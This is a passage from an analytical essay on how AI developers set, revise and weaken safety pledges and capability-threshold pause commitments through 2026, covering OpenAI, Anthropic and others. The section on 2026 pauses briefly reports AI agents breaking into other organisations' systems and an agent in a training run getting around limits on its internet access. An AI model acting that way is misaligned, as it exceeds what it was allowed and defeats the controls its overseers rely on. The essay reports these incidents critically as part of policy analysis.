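The new post does not contain the promise to step aside for a safer project, but Altman did not write that the post replaced the Charter, and a copy of the Charter page from August 2026 still contained the clause in full. Several news reports nevertheless treated the post as a replacement. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, wrote that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years* (2026) said that the company had removed the promise entirely.

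OpenAI does not seem to have explained how the two documents relate or announced any change to the clause since. That is disappointing, because Altman promised in the same post to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the clause still applies, the company could say so in a sentence. If it doesn't, the company would have to explain why to the attorneys general, who had made the Charter a condition of the restructuring only six months earlier. By leaving the text unchanged and not mentioning it, OpenAI avoids saying whether the clause still applies, though this may not be deliberate.

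The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that the principles also justify some of OpenAI's more unusual business decisions, such as buying enormous amounts of computing power, and that Altman reserved the right to change course. This is some reason to discount the post as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe, but Altman's central concern may also be a sincere objection to the clause. He argued that a handful of companies could end up holding all the power that superintelligence brings, and that spreading it widely would be much better. In a blog post that month, which Desmarais quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was for nobody to have the ring.

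Anyone who fears concentrated power above all has a reason to dislike stop-and-assist. If OpenAI joined the leading project, it would reduce racing, but it would also strengthen the leader and leave one fewer independent developer. In 2018 OpenAI described competition close to AGI as a danger. By November 2026, its *People must remain in control of the future* described competition as helping to prevent a concentration of power.

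Such a change would not be time inconsistency if OpenAI had learned something that made concentration of power seem the greater risk, but it is hard to tell whether it had. The 2018 Charter already committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", so OpenAI knew about the problem and still thought stepping aside was right. OpenAI clearly had much more to lose by stepping aside in 2026 than in 2018.

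### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) pieced together the Microsoft clause's history from OpenAI's announcements and press reports. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft could profit from technologies OpenAI built on the way to AGI, but the deal excluded AGI itself, so OpenAI could decide not to commercialise it if that seemed best for humanity.

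The Charter's definition of AGI was a poor basis for a contract because two companies could disagree for years about whether a system outperformed humans at "most economically valuable work", and one of them would lose its rights once a system did. In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI financially. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

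This test would have been easier to apply than the Charter's, but it measured earnings rather than capability. A company could earn $100 billion from a good product that fell well short of AGI, or build AGI and make little money from it. The public record is unclear about which definition the contract used later. The Indian Express gives a version of the Charter's wording as the definition in the agreement that ended in 2026.

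In October 2025, as part of the restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

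Microsoft also made AGI less of a threat to its business in that deal. Its earlier rights had excluded AGI technologies, and Not For Private Gain notes that the deal ended this exclusion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said the restructuring expanded Microsoft's claim to future revenue if OpenAI achieved AGI. He thought the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return. His opinions depended on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume.

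In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. Two months later they signed new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

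### Distance and enforcement

OpenAI wrote or signed both clauses within about a year of each other, and AGI then came closer for both at the same rate. This makes the comparison about as close to a controlled experiment as any in the history of these pledges.

| | Stop-and-assist clause | Microsoft clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A suitable rival comes close to AGI | OpenAI reaches AGI |
| Who loses when it occurs | OpenAI | Microsoft |
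| Who has a contractual right to object | Nobody | Microsoft |
| Judge | Nobody named | An expert panel, from October 2025 |
| Changes to the terms | None known | A reported financial definition in 2023, new terms in 2025, removal in 2026 |

Construal level theory predicts that people will add procedures to a plan as it gets closer. The Microsoft clause followed this pattern, gaining a numerical definition and then a panel. The stop-and-assist clause gained no such details, even though OpenAI had said it would work out the specifics later. If a plan getting closer were enough to make people think about how to carry it out, OpenAI should have started adding details to both clauses.

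Microsoft's financial interest explains the difference better. Suppose, for illustration, that losing its rights early would have cost Microsoft $50 billion. At a 1% chance, the expected cost would have been $500 million, which Microsoft might have accepted as part of a good deal. At a 40% chance, it would have been $20 billion, and removing the risk would have been worth hard negotiation. As in the windfall example, the change in probability would be enough to explain the difference. The known changes also coincided with wider financial deals, including Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and the restructuring in 2025.

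The companies' incentives also explain why only the Microsoft clause got an independent panel. Under that agreement, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI too early, so Microsoft needed protection. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI gains by never finding that the trigger has occurred. The rival or the public needs protection in that case, and neither was in a position to ask for a panel.

This may be why the Charter's wording has lasted so long. Microsoft could have insisted on its rights, so anyone who wanted to escape the AGI clause had to negotiate. OpenAI has not had to negotiate over the stop-and-assist clause, because it can leave the clause on its website without applying it. An unchanged text is therefore very weak evidence that a company still intends to keep its promise.

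Psychological distance could still have played some part. The Microsoft clause is triggered by OpenAI's own success, while the stop-and-assist clause is triggered by a competitor's. People at OpenAI may have found it easier to imagine building AGI themselves than to imagine a competitor getting there first. If so, the stop-and-assist clause would have stayed hypothetical to them while the Microsoft clause became real. Nobody outside the company can check this, and the incentives would have produced the same result without psychological distance.

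The Microsoft clause had someone who could enforce it, but that did not ensure that the parties kept to it, either. Both companies eventually preferred new terms and changed the clause, which they could do without anyone else's consent. Laibson's doubt about paying an outsider to enforce a savings plan applies here too. The public, which was not party to the contract, arguably lost most from the change, because the original arrangement had left OpenAI free to keep AGI off the market for the public's benefit.

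The attorneys general come closest to being able to insist on the stop-and-assist clause. They have no money at stake, but they had something OpenAI wanted, and they used it to bring the Charter into the new company after OpenAI's proposal had left it out. This preserved the promise in writing. To make it work as the Microsoft clause briefly did, they would also have needed a definition, a deadline for answering and someone independent to decide.

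### GPT-6 Astra and the lack of an agreed test

Brockman's remarks in September 2026 would have made it hard to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI. On 3 September, he ended a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), a newsletter that relied on reporting by Axios, he left it to others to judge whether Astra was AGI, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

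To support its case, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a suite of puzzles; and 100% on ExploitBench, a set of security exploits.

These are OpenAI's own figures. Tech Trenches accepts them for the sake of argument but points out that all three tests consist of closed problems with answer keys. Even perfect scores would not answer the question in the Charter, because most paid work has no answer key. The launch materials did not show how Astra met the Charter's definition of AGI.

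OpenAI has a test that comes closer, GDPval, which it introduced in September 2025 to measure how well models perform economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval result in the launch announcement or the accompanying technical document, and argues that this was the omission worth asking about. It concedes that the missing score doesn't disprove Brockman's claim. A high score wouldn't prove it either, since the test consists of separate tasks, while most jobs involve keeping track of people, plans and mistakes over months.

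By then OpenAI had used at least three standards for AGI: performance at most economically valuable work in the Charter, about $100 billion in profits in the reported contract, and Brockman's personal judgement at the launch. A system could meet one of these and fail the others. Under the October 2025 terms, the expert panel would have reviewed a formal declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights would have depended on the result. The companies had removed that condition 129 days before Brockman made his remark, so it had no contractual consequences for either of them.

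Astra could not trigger the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI built it. If Anthropic had launched the same model with the same scores, and its president had given the same welcome to the AGI era, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to believe a competitor's president, how much weight to give Anthropic's self-reported scores, and how much the lack of a test of economic work mattered. OpenAI could have found a defensible reason to reject the AGI claim on each question, and the Charter gives nobody else the power to overrule OpenAI.

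## Pause pledges tied to capability thresholds

A pause pledge should be easier to apply than the stop-and-assist clause, because it covers the developer's own models, which the developer can test. The developer doesn't have to judge a rival's motives or guess what the rival has built in private. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

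### From a test result to a pause

Under these policies, a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping people with modest resources make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a capability threshold it set in advance. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place. Some, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, protect against misuse, and others protect the model's weights from theft. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must pause until they are.

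A pause can apply to releasing a model or to training new ones. Delaying a release costs the developer sales of one finished model. Pausing training is more expensive because it also delays later models. But someone could still steal an unreleased model, so delaying release doesn't remove all the danger.

Developers test only at intervals, so the tests need to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. A later version required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had increased at least fourfold.

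Suppose a developer tests a model after every fourfold increase, and the tests trigger a warning when the model is within a sixfold increase of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoids the warning will have reached two thirds of that level by the next test. If the tests trigger a warning only within a threefold increase, the model could pass the dangerous level before the next test.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, without which a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk. Still, a developer with weak tests could avoid a pause without meaning to and without breaking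 its pledge, because it would not know that its model had reached the threshold.

### Anthropic's pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the basic set and ASL-3 as a stricter set for more capable models. The company has revised the policy at least eight times, but only some revisions affected the pause pledge.

| Version | Date | Main change |
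|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Interim measures allowed when ASL-3 safeguards are late |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New and more detailed capability thresholds |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security requirement for ASL-3 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Unilateral pause pledge removed |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
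| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for an outside trust to request reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | By late July 2026 | Revised AI research threshold |

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their safety policies, compares this with the wording that replaced it in October 2024. Under the new wording, if Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance.

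This change loosened the pledge, since two executives could now decide that a substitute was good enough and carry on. But in version 2.2, Anthropic still promised to pause training if ASL-3 security wasn't ready and a model in development matched one that required it.

Anthropic added detail to some thresholds as its models improved. In March 2025, for instance, it split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one by fully automating entry-level research and the higher one by making AI systems improve dramatically faster. Anthropic also described the safeguards for each in more detail.

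Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That month it also changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or any insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up copy showing it, but the change made the requirement easier to meet just as it was about to apply.

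The ASL-3 episode counts against the simplest psychological account, in which a company makes a promise when it demands little and abandons it when the time comes to act. Anthropic built the filters and put the safeguards in place. But Anthropic says the burden on the company was reasonable, so the episode reveals little about what it would have done if compliance had required a long pause.

### Why Anthropic removed the pause

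In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to delay development and deployment only while it was in the lead. The promise applied only if Anthropic had built a highly capable model, or was about to, and had "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It could stop delaying once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. Under the wording Zhu quotes, Anthropic could continue even if no competitor had released such a model, because its promise applies only if it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. When several developers are nearly level, none of them could have such evidence. As with the suggested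 trigger for OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, the promise would therefore lapse in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed the thresholds, which also weakened its case for asking others to act. It had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question for biological weapons, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers release more powerful models before the studies finish.

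Anthropic had also hoped that governments would respond as models approached the thresholds. It wrote that governments had instead moved slowly and that policymakers had begun to favour competitiveness and economic growth.

Finally, it thought one company might be unable to meet the higher-level requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

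Anthropic had expected this last difficulty when it wrote the policy. It recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. By 2026, it had learned more about whether anyone would help.

Anthropic's handling of its later safety levels also matters for psychological distance. It had defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, so nobody could estimate what keeping the pledge at ASL-4 and above would require. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but it decided this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Instead, it restructured the policy before its models reached those levels.

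This order of events fits construal level theory's prediction that people add procedures to a plan as the planned event gets closer, at least for ASL-3. Plans for the higher levels never reached that stage. Anthropic's own explanation, that it was too early to specify the right safeguards, fits just as well.

The change came later than the early reversal that hyperbolic discounting can produce, but earlier than the last-minute one that beta-delta discounting predicts. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had not declared the threshold crossed, but it could hardly have thought the threshold was remote.

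Anthropic replaced the pledge with public goals and target dates, which it calls a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the goals as nonbinding, but it has met some of them. For example, it planned to build a system that would find weaknesses in its filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal like this is easier to fulfil than a pause pledge because it gives staff something to build and doesn't require the company to give up revenue.

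### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky defends version 3.0 partly by pointing to earlier talk of escape clauses, which would let a developer relax its commitments in some circumstances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from version 2.2 of Anthropic's own policy. If another developer acquired dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would be small. Close readers of version 2.2 could therefore see that the pledge depended partly on what competitors did.

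Some critics reply that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI developers and governments to trust one another and coordinate. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep the promises. He also points out that Karnofsky, who now thinks making specific commitments was a mistake, was not at Anthropic when it made them.

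The escape clause is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. It is a weaker answer to people who joined the company or supported its policies because they expected it to keep the pledge. If staff told them the pledge was binding, a provision about competitors deep in the document would not have corrected that impression.

Under version 2.2, the requirements applied unless another developer had acquired dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead. If nobody knows what competitors are doing, Anthropic would have had to pause under the old policy but could continue under the new one.

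In a second post with the same main title, thezvi calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic can change it at any time, and it mostly requires a strong argument that the risks are acceptable, so he thinks outsiders have little choice but to trust the company's judgement. He sees some value in giving senior executives, the board and the outside trust a chance to veto big advances in capability.

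Anthropic recommends standards for how the whole industry should manage the risks. One commentator thinks Anthropic very likely should at least try very hard to meet those standards itself. He cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fails to meet them even when it is ahead, its experiment in voluntary self-governance will have largely failed.

### A threshold that moved as models approached it

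Although Anthropic removed its pause pledge, it kept measuring its models against thresholds. Under version 3.0, a model would meet the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace of AI progress or the productivity of individual researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the overall pace. That is probably harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast can still be held up by a shortage of computing power.

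Anthropic revised the same threshold again in version 3.4, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to the policy since the previous report. Clarifying a threshold when it starts to matter is reasonable, since that is when people discover its flaws. But that is also when the company has the most to gain from moving the threshold, and an outsider who sees only the new wording can't easily tell whether the company clarified it or moved it.

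By November, documents differed on whether Anthropic had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data from Anthropic, so its disagreement with the company was well informed.

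Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had written in a technical document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

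That is a fair reading, but under a strict pause pledge it would have left unclear when Anthropic had to pause. The company could have had to pause months earlier if the pledge referred to July's models, immediately if it referred to the newest model, or not yet if it referred to the company's forecast. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

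### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold. Fortune described this as a pause that would last until OpenAI could build better controls. Stelling and colleagues point out that the framework did not address withdrawing a model that customers were already using. OpenAI's leaders would make the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, but the board of directors could reverse those decisions.

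OpenAI described the security measures required for High models in detail, but not those required for Critical models. It required independent security audits for High models but gave no details for Critical ones. The Emirati company G42 described its safeguards against misuse for the lower three of its four capability levels, but not for the highest. This closely resembles Anthropic's treatment of ASL-4, and it is what construal level theory would predict.

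Some developers described safeguards for their most dangerous capability levels. Google DeepMind matched its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels and gave reasons for its choices. Meta specified that only a small number of experts could access a model at its critical level. These descriptions were often brief, but they show that a developer can make some decisions about a level before it is close.

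In 2025, OpenAI added a provision allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. Since the halt at Critical is supposed to last until the controls are good enough, lowering the standard for those controls could also shorten the halt.

Several developers have tied their standards to one another's. Google DeepMind compares a model's risks with those of models that are already widely available, and Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Stelling and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its standards, the others may be able to lower theirs. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which raises the opposite concern that a developer with fixed thresholds could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, because an exception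 based on rivals' behavior may make a pledge easier to keep but also makes it least useful when other companies are reckless.

### GPT-6 Astra at Critical

OpenAI first had to decide how to apply its Critical threshold to one of its own models in summer 2026. Outside experts had suggested in July that its agents might have crossed the threshold during the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

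On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began rolling the model out to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

Taken literally, "halt further development" seems to require more than OpenAI did. OpenAI paused the work that fell short of its new controls, which implies that other work on Astra could continue, and it released the model almost immediately after classifying it as Critical.

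OpenAI could answer that the halt was meant to last only until the controls were adequate, so if they were adequate by 1 September, it had no reason to stop. This reading fits the purpose of a pause, which is to give a developer time to prepare safeguards. But it is hard to check, because OpenAI's 2025 framework did not describe the safeguards for Critical models in detail, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare with the controls used for Astra. OpenAI decided both that the model was Critical and that the controls were adequate.

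OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out that classification. If "cannot rule out" had counted as reaching the threshold, the framework would have required a full halt on 7 August. A company that waits until it is sure may have finished its safeguards by the time it declares that a model has reached the threshold, so the declaration does little to disrupt its work. This could happen without bad faith, because understanding a model's abilities often takes about as long as developing controls for them.

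The partial pause was still a real sacrifice, and the framework may well have been part of the reason for it. Without a Critical threshold, OpenAI would have had nothing to announce in August and perhaps less reason to strengthen its controls before release. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with a similar effect.

### Promises to halt at twelve developers

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale for each criterion ran from 0% for a topic the developer didn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

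One criterion was whether the developer had a clear policy to stop development if it could not achieve the required safeguards. Of the twelve developers, four scored 50%, which on this scale means a partial commitment with important gaps, and the other eight scored 25% or less.

| Developer | What it promised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To halt further development at Critical | No mention of withdrawing a released model |
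| Anthropic, version 2.2 | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about release |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system | Applies only if risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

These scores measure what developers wrote, not what they would do. A company could have strict internal rules it never publishes, or make a firm promise and later ignore it. The scoring also involves judgement, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. They assessed Anthropic's framework before version 3.0, so its score for halting would probably be lower now.

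xAI's vague wording has a revealing history. In a draft from February 2025, it included specific capability thresholds. It released its model Grok 4 in July, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. In August, xAI published a final version without them. The draft was never in force, so xAI broke no promise, and it may have had other reasons for the change. But of all the revisions described here, this is the one in which a threshold disappeared most directly after a model had passed it.

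Meta moved in a similar direction more openly. In its earlier policy, the consequence of reaching the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". In 2026, Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and recorded the change in its log. It now needs strong additional evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level before deploying. This is closer to how the other policies work and arguably more realistic, but it replaces a simple refusal with another judgement for Meta to make.

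### How openly developers revise their promises

These examples might not be typical. Zhu collected the published safety frameworks of the same twelve developers to measure how often developers weaken their promises and whether they say so. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of the developers, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, how strongly the company was bound or what a test result would require it to do.

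Of the 306 existing commitments that changed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Zhu's method somewhat overstates the decline. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening, though the share is still 70% without those cases. The total also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as an improvement, just under half of all the changes were for the worse.

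Zhu then checked whether a reader could have learned about each change from the developer's own announcement or change log. Developers published such an account for eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The developers gave no indication of 118 of these changes (30%). For another 134, they mentioned the general type of commitment but not how it had changed. In total, 252 changes (64%) were "silent" in one of these two ways.

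Developers were less open about weakening their promises than about strengthening them. By the stricter standard, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. When Zhu counted only the changes that the account did not mention at all, the difference almost vanished (33% and 30%). So companies don't seem to leave out weakenings entirely more often than strengthenings, but they are more likely to describe them vaguely.

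The lower estimate of the share of changes that went unannounced is also rather unstable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the stricter estimate barely moved. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. Several versions of Claude did the initial classification and the reliability checks, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The classifications agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether the company had announced it.

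Zhu classifies the October 2024 change to Anthropic's pause pledge, which replaced the original promise with interim measures, as silent. He classifies the 2026 removal of the unilateral pause, which Anthropic explained at length, as announced. The removal, in Version 3.0, drew accusations of a broken promise, but anyone relying on Anthropic's own summaries would have missed the earlier weakening.

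Zhu's data offer only a limited test of whether developers weaken promises as their models approach the thresholds, because he did not record how close any model was. Of the commitments that changed, 78% became weaker in revisions before 2026 and 72% afterwards. If proximity to a threshold were the main cause of weakening, one might expect that share to rise as models became more capable. With so few revisions, though, the small fall is only weak evidence against that explanation.

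Some thresholds also became vaguer over time, the opposite of what construal level theory predicts. Google DeepMind, for example, once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of its threshold for AI research. It later removed the number and referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", although it described its definitions as sharper in its announcement.

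New laws give these policies some legal force, but developers can still weaken them. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Pausing a leading model would cost the developer far more than such a fine.

A developer can also change the framework before it would have to pause, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. That would make it much easier to see when a developer was weakening a promise, but would not prevent it from doing so.

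## The pauses of 2026 and the new pledges

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic put off training its next one. AI developers' models had by then reached or come close to several of the thresholds in their policies, so if restraint simply faded as danger approached, the developers should have been least willing to stop during this period. Neither company seems to have been carrying out a written pledge at the time.

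### What the two companies stopped

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, meant to prepare models for deployment. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Brockman has said that after the Hugging Face attack, the company held a "security sprint", pausing 25% of its production engineering projects and moving the engineers to securing its systems (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

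The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so the pause had a condition for ending but no fixed length.

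In November, OpenAI wrote that it had paused to do safety and security work "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It didn't mention its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and was still training models on 20 September, so the classification alone had not stopped the training.

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests, and notes that the decision came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up a launch, but the decision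 didn't by itself stop research on later models.

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time, and that it wanted at least six weeks to improve them. Amodei said no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

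In the meantime, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Scripps News reported that Amodei described Anthropic's setbacks in launching models as "costly delays". He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will extend the delay (Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*).

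In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. Nine months later it delayed training anyway, and Amodei attributed the delay to a standard the company had recently set. A company can evidently weaken its written promises and still show more restraint in practice.

It is also hard to verify how much restraint Anthropic showed. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading, though most people heard about it afterwards.

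Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The Washington Post observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued to release advanced models despite public calls to slow down, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

These pauses are good evidence against the idea that developers will refuse to make any sacrifice once the danger is close. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would give up its competitive position. The longest delay described in 2026 is probably one Amodei mentioned in October. He wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month ...". Even then, Anthropic was only delaying the release of a model it had already built. Amodei still considers stopping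 AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

### When the harm is also close

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both these pauses and broken promises. In the earlier example, the company with k = 0.25 broke its pledge because the benefit of 150 came four years after the cost of 100.

But the benefit of a pause is mostly the harm it prevents, and the timing of that harm may not depend on when the pause happens. Suppose a company expects a disaster in 2030 and can pause in any earlier year at a cost of 100. The later it pauses, the less time there is between the cost and the benefit.

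| Years from the pause to the harm it prevents | Present value of preventing the harm | Cost of pausing | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.0 | 100 | Continue |
| 3 | 85.7 | 100 | Continue |
| 2 | 100.0 | 100 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 120.0 | 100 | Pause |

With a year to go, preventing the harm is worth 150/(1 + 0.25 × 1), or 120, so the company pauses. Four years ahead, it would have refused. In this version, the company becomes more willing to pause as the harm gets closer, even though its impatience stays the same.

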